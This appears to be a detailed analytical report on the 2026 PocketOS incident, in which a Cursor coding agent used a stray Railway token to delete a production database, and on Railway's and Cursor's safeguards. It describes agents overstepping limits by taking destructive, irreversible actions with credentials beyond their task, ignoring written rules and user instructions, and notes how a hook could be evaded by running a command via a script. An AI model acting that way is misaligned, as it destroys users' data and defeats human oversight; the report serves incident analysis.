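He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were part of the platform's design and put every customer with live data at risk. He criticized the instant deletion, the tokens with unrestricted permissions, the storage of backups in the same volume as the data, and the long wait for an answer about recovery. He also said customers had been asking for narrower tokens for years. Railway later accepted some of these criticisms and disputed the rest.

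Crane also accused Railway of courting the users most at risk. On 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a service that lets agents operate it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. He wrote that the service used the same unrestricted tokens. This supports his complaint about Railway's direction, but the command he published went straight to Railway's ordinary API, so the MCP service played no visible part in the deletion.

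### Why he stressed the model and the rules

Crane spent two paragraphs on the quality of his setup. He expected AI companies to say that he "should have used a better model", which would have blamed the deletion on a customer trying to save money. PocketOS was running Claude Opus 4.6, which he called the most capable model in the industry, rather than Composer, Cursor's smaller and faster model, or a model Cursor had picked automatically to cut costs. Similarly, the project rules were his answer to the objection that he should have given the agent explicit instructions.

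The argument rebuts that reply. If a customer can buy the top model, write rules for it and still lose a database, then a better model and firmer wording are not enough protection. The choice of model may still matter, because one failure doesn't show how often a cheaper model would have failed.

Crane also called the setup "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". That is doubtful, because by his own account Cursor's advice included human approval for privileged operations, and he did not say whether PocketOS had set the agent to ask for approval before running commands.

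According to ServiceNow, the most common reaction online was some version of "You are responsible for your system." The founder had prepared for a different objection, and the quality of the model doesn't answer this one.

### The five demands

Crane ended with five minimum conditions that a company should meet before it markets agent access to an API that can destroy data.

| Demand | Failure behind it | Likely effect on 24 April |
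|---|---|---|
| Destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete | Railway's API deleted the volume on one request | A person would have had the chance to refuse |
| Customers can limit a token by operation, environment and resource | A token made for web domains could delete volumes | Railway's API would have refused the request, if PocketOS had limited the token |
| Backups stay outside the volume they protect | The backups appeared to vanish with the data | The agent would still have deleted the volume, but PocketOS could have restored it sooner |
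| Hosting companies publish recovery terms | Railway gave no answer for more than a day | None on the deletion; Crane would have known what help to expect |
| System prompts are not the only safety layer | The agent did not follow its written rules | Depends on the control added |

Four of Crane's five demands concern the hosting company. Even in the fifth, which names the sellers of AI agents, he asked for enforcement "in the integrations themselves", meaning the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions. Cursor comes first among the companies he accused, but he asked for hardly any change to it. He asked for no change to the model, which fits his view that instructions in a prompt are only advisory.

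The demand for confirmation drew the clearest objection. A commentary published by O'Reilly, the programming-book publisher, called it a misunderstanding of APIs, which are meant to let programs work without a person present. It argued that a customer who wants a human check has to build one. ServiceNow sided with Crane, arguing that hosting companies must now design for API calls made by AI agents.

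Both positions have some merit. A programmer decides in advance that a conventional script should delete a volume, whereas the PocketOS agent chose to delete one during its task, when no person had considered it. But requiring confirmation would also stop the conventional script. Delaying deletion avoids much of this conflict because the script can continue and the customer can still undo a mistake.

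The confirmation steps Crane suggested also differ in how well they would stop an agent. One was to require typing the volume's name, but an agent that can look up the name can type it too. Confirmation by text message or email would be harder for an agent to complete, provided it has no access to the phone or inbox.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents that damage their users' files, describes a dilemma between safety and autonomy. People use agents to avoid supervising every step, and someone who has to approve dozens of commands an hour will probably stop reading them. Crane's demand would require few confirmations because it covers only destructive operations, which should be rare.

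O'Reilly's commentary supported the founder's demands for narrower tokens and clearer recovery terms. It also proposed making tokens expire, which was not on his list. The agent could not have used an expired token from an old file, and might have had to ask a person for a new one.

### Was it inevitable?

Crane wrote that the failures at the two companies had made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable". "Inevitable" is too strong for PocketOS in particular, because the agent had to meet an obstacle, decide to get around it by deleting something, find the token and pick a volume that held live data. Railway's design left the last step unprotected but did not cause the earlier ones.

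The word is easier to defend if it means that a loss like this was bound to happen to somebody. Cursor had more than a million daily users in December 2025, according to Contrary Research, a research site run by an investment firm. Suppose, for illustration, that each user had a one-in-a-million chance per day of an agent destroying a live database. About one such loss would then happen each day, and the chance of a week without any would be below 0.1%. But a company with five Cursor users would face a risk of only about 0.2% a year.

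PocketOS's own risk was presumably higher than average, because the agent could reach a token that could delete volumes. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, called the outcome "predictable". An informed observer could indeed have foreseen this kind of accident without knowing which company it would happen to. The commentary was less reliable on the aftermath, since on 4 May it described PocketOS as still working from its three-month-old backup.

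### Was it systemic?

Crane claimed that the failure was systemic, both because of how the parts of this system fit together and because the same weakness runs through the whole industry. His evidence for the first claim is much better. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, and a delay before the deletion took effect would have let PocketOS undo it. The agent could also have stopped and asked. ServiceNow described the products involved as separate tools, each built on the assumption that something else would catch a mistake.

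The fact that several things went wrong together does not settle how to divide the blame. The loss also would not have happened if PocketOS had not kept the token in a project file, which Crane did not count among the failures. His phrase about everything failing "in one Friday afternoon" suggests a more remarkable coincidence than there was. The token's powers and the API's instant deletion were in place before that Friday, so a bad request from a person or a program could already have caused a deletion.

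Crane also wrote that "both safeguards failed simultaneously", meaning Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules. Both were instructions to the same model, and a model that fails to follow one set is likely to fail to follow the other. Their joint failure is therefore less surprising than the failure of two independent safeguards would be.

The evidence for blaming the whole industry is stronger for some charges than for others. O'Reilly's commentary noted that large hosting companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure commonly let customers limit what a token can do. Railway was behind its competitors on that point, so the failure was not industry-wide. The commentary also said that a valid deletion request to AWS, Azure or Google Cloud would have permanently destroyed the data unless the customer had a separate backup. Instant, irreversible deletion is therefore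 closer to an industry norm, and PocketOS may have been lucky that Railway was its host.

Other coding agents have caused damage too. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on the loss at DataTalks.Club, which involved Claude Code. The founder of DataTalks.Club, Grigorev, talked about "mistakes I made" and hoped others would add safeguards to their workflows. The O'Reilly commentary mentioned a client whose agent had searched for a more powerful token and found one. These cases make it unlikely that Cursor or Railway was uniquely careless, but they are too few to show how most of the industry builds its products.

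O'Reilly's commentary treated AI as an amplifier of ordinary weaknesses. In its account, a person making the same mistakes would have worked more slowly and might have noticed in time. Crane partly agreed, since he called Railway's all-powerful tokens a "2015-era oversight". He complained that companies were now inviting agents into systems that had been unsafe for years.

### The list of earlier Cursor incidents

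Crane argued that PocketOS was not an isolated case, listing five items under the claim that Cursor's safety had failed "catastrophically" before. The items vary widely in quality.

The first is the complaint from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Crane wrote that the agent deleted files and ended processes despite being told to halt. His wording closely follows *Cursor AI Agent Executed Destructive Operations Despite Explicit User Instructions*, a write-up by the software vendor MintMCP. In the original forum thread, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), the agent deleted the files before the user gave the instruction, which came during the attempted repairs.

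The full instruction was "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The user probably meant that the agent should not start the tests, since it could hardly repair anything without running commands. According to the incident report, the agent tried to start processes anyway, and also worked on a machine it had been told to leave alone. But the agent wrote that report itself, at the user's request, so the report has some of the same weaknesses as the PocketOS "confession".

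The damage was limited. The user recovered the files on one machine from git, and the report listed only a possible loss of test results on the other. The Cursor employee who called it a critical bug also asked for a screenshot and for confirmation that Plan Mode had been active. The user didn't answer in the thread but may have replied to Cursor privately. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier version of the one at PocketOS, so the case might equally have been listed as Anthropic's failure.

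Crane's second item is about a user who lost a dissertation and an operating system after asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. Crane did not give the user's name or the date. The third is a "$57K CMS deletion incident" (a CMS, or content management system, is software for editing a website). He gave no details, and the deletion may not have been an accident.

The closest known match is a project in which Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, deliberately moved the company's own website off its CMS. Melvær's *You should never build a CMS* describes the move from the point of view of Sanity, which lost Cursor as a customer. Cursor's *Refactoring Legacy Codebases*, a notice for an online talk, advertised the move as a three-day success with no downtime. Both put the cost at about $260 and neither mentions $57,000, so Crane may have meant something else. If he did mean this project, it does not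 belong on a list of safety failures.

The fifth item, an opinion piece in The Register headed "Cursor is better at marketing than coding", is criticism and not an incident.

The fourth, the reports on Cursor's forum, is the best evidence of a pattern, though Crane cited none of the reports individually. In *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a user running Opus 4.6 complained that the agent had switched itself out of Plan Mode and begun damaging files. The reply called this "a class of bug we're already tracking" and linked to three similar reports from the previous couple of weeks. A reply in *Critical incident*, about a deleted Documents folder, linked to other threads in which users said they had lost a whole drive or files across their system.

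Cursor therefore had a recurring fault in Plan Mode and repeated complaints about deleted files, but it is unclear how common either was. A reply in *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* said that such deletions happened "quite rarely", though some users did report them. Support forum posts are a poor measure of frequency because people post when something breaks and many users never post. An unknown number of the million daily users also had agents that deleted something without their noticing or complaining.

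Crane's list is selective, but it shows a real pattern. It is enough to show that people could have foreseen such a failure. It cannot show that Cursor was more dangerous than its competitors, and the Plan Mode bug is relevant to PocketOS only if the agent was in Plan Mode, which Crane's post does not claim.

### How his position changed

Crane's view of Railway softened as soon as the data came back. On Saturday he was "appalled" by its response and told readers to reconsider using it. After the recovery he wrote that he had "always LOVED the service stack and tooling" and wanted to help improve it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the post.

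Crane was especially inconsistent about Cooper, Railway's chief executive. In Saturday's post he complained that Cooper had not responded publicly, although the post quoted Cooper's reply to his first alert, that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Perhaps Crane meant that Cooper had been silent since then. By Tuesday he was praising Cooper in an interview with ABC News. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), he said that "the moment he found out, he stepped in fast". That is hard to reconcile with an alert on Friday and a recovery on Sunday, unless Cooper did not realise on Friday how serious the loss was.

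The recovery disproved one part of Crane's post. He had offered two explanations for Railway's hesitation, that the data was gone or that the company had no real way to recover it and was scrambling to invent one. Railway in fact had off-site backups. His other technical complaints did not depend on permanent data loss, and his demand for published recovery terms arguably became stronger, because the backups existed while he was waiting and he had no way of knowing.

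He also accepted more responsibility. In the post, he had written that PocketOS would never have kept the token had it known what the token could do, which he said Railway had not told him. He later told The Register that his own company was responsible for exposing the key. This was consistent with his complaint about the token's powers, but the post had not blamed PocketOS.

He remained enthusiastic about AI, telling Leib that he would keep using it every day and that "you'd be stupid not to". His post had objected to the way companies connected coding agents to live systems, not to their use. But in the interview he spoke less about the two companies' actions and more about what "we" had failed to understand. "I thought we were protected", he said, adding that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

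By the ServiceNow interview in May, Crane was presenting the deletion as a lesson for other companies. When Regan asked what he had changed, Crane showed his new setup on screen. ServiceNow's article does not describe the setup, so its readers cannot tell whether the same agent would now face an enforced control.

Crane promised an article on whether responsibility lay with the model or with the way companies had connected it. It does not appear to have come out, though he may have addressed the question in less noticed posts on X. Under the heading "The architecture, not the AI model, is to blame", ServiceNow wrote that the model "didn't fail", but conceded later in the same article that the agent had not assessed the situation, decided or acted well. Crane also called for changes to the surrounding software, but unlike ServiceNow, he left open how much of the blame belonged to the model.

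Crane had also written that PocketOS had "contacted legal counsel". No lawsuit by the company is publicly known, though a private settlement might not have been disclosed. The recovery would have reduced any claim for lost data. By 29 April, Cooper had told ABC News that Railway was working with Crane on improvements to its platform.

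## What did Railway admit, and what did it dispute?

Railway admitted that its API had deleted a customer's data with no way to undo it, and that customers could easily create a token with more access than they needed. It rejected Crane's claims that nobody could restrict a token's access and that deleting the volume had also deleted the backups. The company took a few days to settle on this position.

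Cooper first responded on the Friday, saying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". According to Crane, he added "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab later described such tests for the Railway Agent, an assistant built into Railway's dashboard, so Cooper may have assumed at first that Railway's own agent was responsible. Those tests did not apply to a command that Cursor's agent sent straight to the API.

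By Tuesday Railway was saying nearly the opposite. Abdelwahab wrote that the request carried valid credentials and that the API "honored it", as it would have for a person typing a command or a script deploying new code. That wording implies that the API worked as intended. But Cooper then blamed a "rogue customer AI" for calling a legacy endpoint, an old entry point kept so that existing programs still work. The word "legacy" implies that the agent had found something obsolete.

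Railway's documentation gives little support for calling the function "legacy". A copy of *Manage Volumes with the Public API* from ten days before the deletion listed deleting a volume alongside creating and renaming one, with no sign that the function was out of date. Abdelwahab wrote that customers' deployment scripts relied on the API working this way, and Railway kept the function after the deletion and added a delay. Cooper may have meant the older code behind the function, which skipped the delay that the dashboard had.

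### Two ways to delete a volume

When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed a link for restoring the data. The API's "volumeDelete" command had no such delay. The dashboard runs on the same API, according to Railway's *Public API*, but its delete button used a different function. A reply in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, apparently posted on behalf of Railway's staff, explained this shortly after the PocketOS deletion.

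Railway had promoted its "48-hour grace period" as a protection against accidents in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a post by Abdelwahab that was online by February 2026. He argued that when people wipe a live system by mistake, the cause is their tools rather than a lack of skill. A customer who knew only about the grace period could easily have assumed that it applied everywhere. The API documentation did warn that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", but it did not mention that the dashboard worked differently.

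At least one other customer had already lost data this way. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached to it at the same location. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of the volumes with the same "volumeDelete" API command, but chose the one that held the production data. The post mentions no AI agent.

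A Railway employee replied that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48 hours apply only to deletions made in the dashboard. The forum gives only approximate dates for replies, but the employee almost certainly wrote before 24 April, because the reply describes the API as it worked before Railway changed it. So Railway already knew that a single API command could destroy a production database when Cooper wrote that this shouldn't be possible. Cooper himself may not have known, since the warning was in a support thread and a line of documentation.

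The customer had asked for any snapshot or backup that Railway's infrastructure might hold. The employee who replied did not mention the off-site copies that Railway described two weeks later, but did mention a duplicate thread, where Railway may have offered more help. If it did not, two customers made nearly identical requests within two weeks, and the one whose post had reached millions got the data back.

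The API documentation also suggests how an agent working in staging could have deleted production data. Railway distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which it defines as a volume in a specific environment. One volume can apparently have instances in both staging and production, and the delete command takes the ID of the whole volume. An agent that looked up that ID in staging could therefore have deleted the data in both environments. That would fit the agent's explanation, but neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed it.

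### Could PocketOS have restricted its token?

Crane wrote that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it had unlimited administrator powers. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered four levels of access and that PocketOS had used the broadest. A December 2026 copy of the *Public API* page lists the same four levels.

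| Credential | What it reaches | Railway's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Personal scripts and work on a developer's own machine |
| Workspace token | All projects in one workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deployments and automation for a single service |
| OAuth, a standard for granting access through a browser login | Whatever the user approves | Outside apps that act for a user |

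Project tokens evidently existed before the deletion, so Crane was wrong about environments. Around January 2026, a customer, jjao, wrote in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that they had thought Railway had only project and account tokens, and hadn't realised that the workspace token they were using was a different type. A token limited to staging was therefore available, and it should not have been able to delete anything in production.

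He was right about operations, because none of the three token types lets a customer allow changes to web domains while forbidding the deletion of volumes. This weakens Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" for PocketOS. The token was meant for adding and removing custom domains, which companies mostly need for the live version of a service. If PocketOS did too, the narrowest token that would have worked was a project token for production. Railway's documentation lists no operations that such a token excludes, so it might also have allowed the deletion of the production volume.

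A customer could restrict operations indirectly. When mariocodesforfun asked on the forum whether the API offered read-only access, someone replied that a token should inherit the permissions of the user who created it. PocketOS could perhaps have created a second user with a limited role and used that user's token. Crane's statement that the API had no role-based access control was therefore too sweeping, but a developer automating one small job is unlikely to think of creating a separate user for it.

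Before the PocketOS deletion, another customer in the same thread had asked for something simpler, a read-only token, for peace of mind when using AI agents with Railway. The thread supports Crane's complaint about unmet demand, though it spans months rather than years.

Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice clear, and that "the path of least resistance" gave PocketOS too much access. Railway's documentation supports his account, since it says that customers get a token for all their workspaces if they pick "No workspace" from a menu instead of a specific one. A November 2025 copy of Railway's *Use the Public API* describes the same design under older names. Anyone who did not choose a team received a token with access to all their resources.

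The page did include this information, along with an instruction not to share such a token. Abdelwahab did not contradict Crane's complaint that the token-creation screen had given no warning. Railway's staff also sometimes had to recommend the broadest token. jjao's problem came from using a narrower token, and staff advised switching to an account token because the resources in question required one.

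### What happened to the backups

Crane based his claim about backups on a caveat listed at the foot of Railway's documentation page *Backups*: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The same page calls the backups "copy-on-write", which means that a backup shares unchanged data with the live volume and needs extra space only for the differences. Such backups are quick to make and work well for undoing a bad change, but they usually sit on the same storage as the original, so they offer little protection if that storage is lost.

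Abdelwahab replied that Railway has two kinds of backup. Customers can schedule their own backups, which Railway keeps for 6 to 89 days depending on how often it makes them. The off-site copies, which he called "disaster backups", cover every customer, including those who haven't scheduled any.

Even in December 2026, the *Backups* page did not mention the disaster backups. A customer reading it would conclude, as Crane did, that deleting a volume destroyed every copy Railway had. That conclusion was wrong, but Railway's documentation still supports it for the scheduled backups, the only ones a customer could see or restore.

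It is less clear what happened to PocketOS's scheduled backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the API command set off a "cascading delete on the model", which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. In a cascading delete, removing one database record also removes the records that depend on it. "The model" presumably means Railway's own records of the volume and its backups. If so, the list of backups would have been empty while at least some of the data survived.

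Abdelwahab did not say whether Railway restored PocketOS from the scheduled backups or from the off-site copy. If the scheduled backups had survived, Railway had only lost track of them, and "look unavailable" was accurate. If only the off-site copy was left, the scheduled backups were gone, and the phrase made their loss sound like a display problem.

### What Railway changed, and what it left alone

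Railway's main fix was to give the API the same 48-hour delay on deletions as the dashboard. The delay was in place by 28 April, and Railway announced it to all customers on 1 May. Railway's *Changelog #0288* opens by admitting that "one curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is the program the agent had used to send its command). It also concedes that API deletions previously had "no recovery path". Customers could not undo a deletion themselves, although Railway had just recovered PocketOS's data.

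The delay works in practice. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer complained in August that every way of deleting an unwanted volume reported success but left the volume in place. Railway replied automatically that one of the attempts had worked and the volume would disappear after 48 hours. The customer could not shorten the wait. This is a small nuisance for people who mean to delete something, and it will happen far more often than anyone needs to recover deleted data.

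Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so the 48-hour delay would have let him restore the volume that afternoon. It would help less if a customer were slower to notice. For example, an archive that nobody opens at weekends could be deleted on a Friday afternoon and gone for good by Sunday afternoon, before anyone noticed. The delay also applies only to deleting a volume, so it would not help if an agent used a database's password to empty the database and left the volume in place.

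Railway now delays deleting backups too, according to Abdelwahab. The line about wiping a volume was still on the *Backups* page in December. It may still be correct, since a delay postpones the loss of the backups but doesn't move them to the separate storage Crane asked for.

Railway promised much less on tokens than Crane wanted. Abdelwahab wrote only that the company would "take another look" at the process so that customers could see how much access each token gives. Railway's documentation has become more explicit. A guide to securing live projects, online by October, warns that a leaked token is "only as dangerous as its scope" and tells customers to use the narrowest one that works. Railway's *Access groups* advises treating a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

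But the token types have not changed. In December Railway's documentation still listed account, workspace and project tokens, and customers still could not limit any of them to particular operations. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (dimau), a customer asked how to let an AI agent work safely on a live project. The accepted answer, from about August, was that read-only tokens did not exist. It suggested written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS had also had written instructions when its database was deleted.

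The exception is OAuth, for which Railway was describing viewer, member and admin permissions by August, with access that expires after an hour. Viewer permission is close to the read-only credential customers wanted, but Railway offers it to people building apps, who must first register their app. A developer writing a short script would still normally create an ordinary token.

Railway also still suggests account tokens for "local development". A developer who follows that advice will keep the most powerful type of token on the machine where a coding agent reads files and runs commands, as PocketOS did.

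### How well the blog post works as a defence

Railway admitted fault more clearly than Tom's Hardware suggested when it wrote that the company "appears to admit some culpability". Abdelwahab acknowledged the missing delay, the confusing token process and the disappearing backup list, all of which Railway had designed. Few companies concede that much four days after an incident while a customer is consulting lawyers, though the admissions were easier to make than they would have been on Saturday because the data was back.

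He was less fair about how the agent got past Railway's protections. He wrote that Railway had already built many safeguards and that the agent "just skipped past them" by using the API. The employee who answered the customer in April had written that "the GraphQL API bypasses this safeguard", referring to the format in which Railway's API takes requests. The employee's version is more accurate, because the agent sent a documented command to a public API that had no delay to skip.

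Several of the safeguards in the post would not have helped. One is Guardrails, a feature that lets workspace administrators switch off certain actions for other members. When the post came out, the feature's two settings covered exposing services to the public internet, not deletion. The claim in the post's title that guardrails fix the problem is true only if "guardrails" means safeguards in general. Abdelwahab also listed separate environments, "so an action in one doesn't reach into another", but the PocketOS agent had an account token, which covers all environments.

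The post attributes the deletion largely to differences between agents and people. Abdelwahab argued that a person knows why they are running a command and understands that staging and production are different, while an agent works from an interpretation that can drift. This argument has some merit, since an agent can act in seconds and has no stake in the business. But less than two weeks earlier, antjanlaban had deleted a production database with the same command, and gave no sign of having used an agent. Abdelwahab did not mention that case, which would have made the API look like the larger problem.

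In *Railway*, a Latent Space podcast episode published on 20 May, Cooper said that an AI agent maintaining live systems will destroy a production database if it has no safe way to copy volumes and test changes, and that "it's not a matter of if, but when". He may have recorded the interview before the PocketOS deletion. Either way, his view is close to Crane's claim that the loss was "inevitable", and it does not fit well with blaming a rogue AI. If such accidents are certain to happen, a hosting company that invites agents in has to plan for them.

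### Can an agent "go rogue" through Railway's own connection?

Abdelwahab recommended that customers connect their agents through Railway's remote MCP server instead of the ordinary API. He wrote that the server offers only a fixed set of tools, so "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The server had been open for public testing since 17 April, a week before the deletion.

The server's login is safer than a token in a file. According to Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026), the user logs in through a browser, chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and can withdraw access at any time. The credentials are short-lived, and nobody has to save a token on disk. So Crane was wrong to claim that the server used the same unrestricted tokens.

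At launch the server had seven tools, and the announcement lists none for deleting a volume. But two of them still make the claim "not possible" hard to defend. One, "accept-deploy", applies changes that are waiting for review. Railway labels it as destructive "so the client prompts before running it". The client is a program such as Cursor, so whether a person sees the prompt depends on that program and the user's settings. A user who has set Cursor to approve everything automatically may never see it.

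The other tool, "railway-agent", passes a request in ordinary language to Railway's own agent, which then works out the steps. Railway calls it an "escape hatch" for jobs that the other tools do not cover. It counts as one of the seven tools, but it is hardly narrow, because it accepts any request in words. Railway's agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, and Abdelwahab gave removing a database as an example of a change that can be held. The server's design does not rule out a coding agent asking Railway's agent to prepare the removal and then approving it with "accept-deploy", though nobody is known to have done this, Railway's agent might refuse, and the 48-hour delay would now apply to the volume.

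The server also restricts only the agents that use it. Installing it at PocketOS would not have removed the token from the developer's machine or stopped the agent from using the token. As of August, Railway instructed coding agents working in a user's terminal to use its command-line program, which keeps a login session on the machine. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, the credentials it can reach matter more than how carefully Railway designed the server it would prefer agents to use.

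## What have Cursor and Anthropic said?

Neither Cursor, which makes the coding tool, nor Anthropic, which makes the model, is known to have made a public statement about the PocketOS deletion. Railway's chief executive, by contrast, replied to Crane the same day, and the company later gave its side in a blog post and in comments to reporters.

Reporters asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. The Guardian reported that Anthropic had not immediately responded, and Business Insider reportedly had no immediate comment from Cursor. Live Science was still waiting to hear from Anthropic when it added Railway's reply to its article. Leib wrote on 29 April that ABC News had contacted both companies. On 4 May, TechRepublic quoted Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing at Railway, but nobody from Cursor or Anthropic. Bedell said much of the delay in recovering the data arose because a support engineer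 thought someone was already working on Crane's ticket, which Railway's blog post had not mentioned.

There is also no known later statement from executives or spokespeople at either company, or from staff on Cursor's support forum. A passing remark on social media could have gone unnoticed, and either company may have written to Crane privately.

Some reporters were confused about which company made which product, and Cursor is not known to have corrected them. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", but Anthropic only supplies some of the models Cursor offers. Leib described Cursor as Railway's editor and wrote that Railway's blog post had presented new guardrails that "Cursor now uses", but those were changes to Railway's own platform. Readers of ABC News could easily have concluded that Cursor had responded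 to the deletion with a fix.

### What Cursor had promised

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane judged Cursor against what it had published about "Destructive Guardrails", human approval and Plan Mode.

The phrase "Destructive Guardrails" does not appear in the May 2026 versions of Cursor's main pages on agent safety. Crane may have taken it from another page, or Cursor may have changed its wording in the two weeks after the deletion. He quoted Cursor as promising that these guardrails "can stop" dangerous commands, which suggests that the customer has to set them up.

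The closest match is a feature called hooks. A hook is a small program that the customer writes and Cursor runs at a set point, such as just before the agent executes a command, which the hook can then block. Cursor suggests using one to block database "DROP" statements, which delete tables of data. The feature protects only customers who have written hooks, and Crane did not mention having any.

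Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* distinguishes "security controls" from "LLM steering", which is close to the distinction between enforced controls and instructions. (Claude is an LLM, or large language model.) Security controls, such as hooks and approval prompts, are limits that hold whatever the model suggests. LLM steering is text that only makes good behaviour more likely. Project rules like PocketOS's count as steering, and Cursor calls them "suggestions, not guarantees".

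Crane also wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He and Cursor agree about how rules work, so his complaint is that Cursor's marketing gave customers a different impression. The known copy of the page dates from 10 May, so Cursor may have added the plain wording after the deletion. But it had not relied on rules alone before then. An October 2025 copy of Cursor's *Agent Security* described limits on what an agent can do, including manual approval of sensitive actions, as the company's "primary protection".

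Customers got less careful advice on Cursor's support forum. In autumn 2025, a customer reported in *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations* that the agent had wiped a database on their own machine, even though the prompt included the words "No destructive ops". The reply agreed that the model had "ignored clear safety rules" and first recommended adding another rule against destructive database operations. It did not mention hooks or approval settings.

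That exchange supports Crane's claim that PocketOS's setup was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do", since a customer who followed the forum's advice would have ended up with written rules much like his. Following the documentation, however, would have meant adding something the model could not ignore.

### Would the default settings have stopped the command?

On Cursor's default settings, the agent should have been able to read the Railway token but not to use it without someone's approval.

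Cursor describes those defaults inconsistently. In *LLM Safety and Controls*, it says every terminal command needs the user's approval, but Cursor's *Terminal*, also from May, describes commands running automatically inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files a command can change and which internet addresses it can reach. Either arrangement should have interrupted the deletion.

A sandboxed command can read any file on the machine that the user can read, so the sandbox would not have stopped the agent from finding a token in an unrelated file. Cursor restricts network access much more tightly, either blocking it or allowing only a built-in list of addresses, mostly sites for downloading software and the services of large cloud providers. Railway's API is not on the list, so the agent's request should have failed. Cursor would then have asked the user whether to skip the command,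 run it without restrictions, or add it to an allowlist of commands that always run that way.

The sandbox was probably available to PocketOS. The sandbox requires version 2.0 of Cursor on a Mac, and customers were already using that version in November 2025. Crane has not said which version of Cursor or which operating system PocketOS used.

Several settings remove these protections. "Run Everything" lets the agent execute any command without asking, and the May 2026 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* tells customers never to use it. Commands on the allowlist skip the sandbox, so a developer who had added curl to that list, perhaps to test a web service, might have allowed the deletion to run without a prompt. Choosing "Allow All" for network access would also have let a sandboxed command reach Railway.

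Therefore, either someone at PocketOS approved the command or had loosened the settings earlier, or Cursor's own controls failed. Crane did not say which in his post. If the controls failed, he had a much stronger case against Cursor than the one he made, because the failure would have been in an enforced control, not just a written rule. Cursor had a good defence if PocketOS had switched the controls off, but it never used that defence in public.

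The remaining protections have narrower limits than their names suggest.

| Safeguard | Type | What weakens it or switches it off | Likely effect on the PocketOS command |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and project rules | Instruction | The model may not follow them | Did not prevent it |
| Approval of each command | Enforced control | "Run Everything", the allowlist, or a user who approves without reading | A person would have seen the command first |
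| Sandbox | Enforced control | "Run Everything", the allowlist, or "Allow All" for the network | Should have blocked the request to Railway |
| Hooks | Enforced control | Nothing happens unless the customer writes one | Could have refused any command containing "volumeDelete" |
| File-Deletion Protection | Enforced control on Cursor's own file tools | Does not cover terminal commands | None |
| .cursorignore, a list of files to keep from the agent | Partial control | The agent may find another way to read them | Might have hidden the token |
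| Plan Mode | Instruction, with a software switch for leaving the mode | Faults in the switch, or a model that ignores the text | Unknown, since it may not have been on |

File-Deletion Protection is the easiest of these settings to misunderstand. In *MAJOR debilitating bug*, a customer whose computer stopped working after an agent's session learned that the setting covers only Cursor's own file operations. Terminal commands can still delete files, and bypass the Recycle Bin. The PocketOS agent deleted nothing on the user's machine, so the setting could not have helped.

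Hooks can also be bypassed, although Cursor lists them among its hard boundaries. A hook that searches for the word "volumeDelete" would have caught the command as the agent wrote it. If the agent had instead run the same request from a script, the command would have contained only the script's name, and the hook would have missed it. The sandbox is stronger in this respect because it blocks the connection however the agent words the command.

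TechRepublic quoted David Gerard, who writes the AI-sceptic site Pivot to AI, as saying that the industry's guardrails are "kludged on top after the fact", either as filters on a model's output or as extra instructions. That fairly describes allowlists and project rules, but it leaves out the sandbox, which doesn't depend on recognising dangerous commands or on the model following instructions not to write them.

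Cursor has also given customers a reason to loosen the strictest setting. It warns in *LLM Safety and Controls* that approving every action makes work "tedious" and says most teams prefer to block dangerous operations with hooks. That is sensible advice for a company with staff to write and maintain hooks, but a small company might stop requiring approval for every action and never set them up.

### Was the agent in Plan Mode?

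Plan Mode matters because its rule would have covered the deletion. According to text that users have copied into bug reports, Cursor tells the model in this mode that it "MUST NOT make any edits" or run any tool that does more than read. An agent that deleted a volume under that instruction would have disobeyed a direct order, whereas neither of the rules in the agent's "confession" was clearly a direct order. Cursor would also have broken one of its most specific promises.

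The evidence that Plan Mode was on is thin, since it rests on one Hacker News commenter's report of what Crane wrote on X. Crane left the claim out of his long post, although it would have been his strongest criticism of Cursor.

The agent's reply is also weak evidence against the claim that Plan Mode was on. In listing the rules it had broken, the agent quoted Cursor's rule about git commands, which doesn't fit the deletion well, but left out Plan Mode's ban, which fits it exactly. It would probably have mentioned the ban if that text had been in its prompt.

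Crane and the sceptics could both be partly right. Cursor had a recurring fault that moved sessions out of Plan Mode without the user's consent. Crane could have started in Plan Mode and believed he was still in it after Cursor's software had told the agent to begin work, so the agent would have had no ban to quote.

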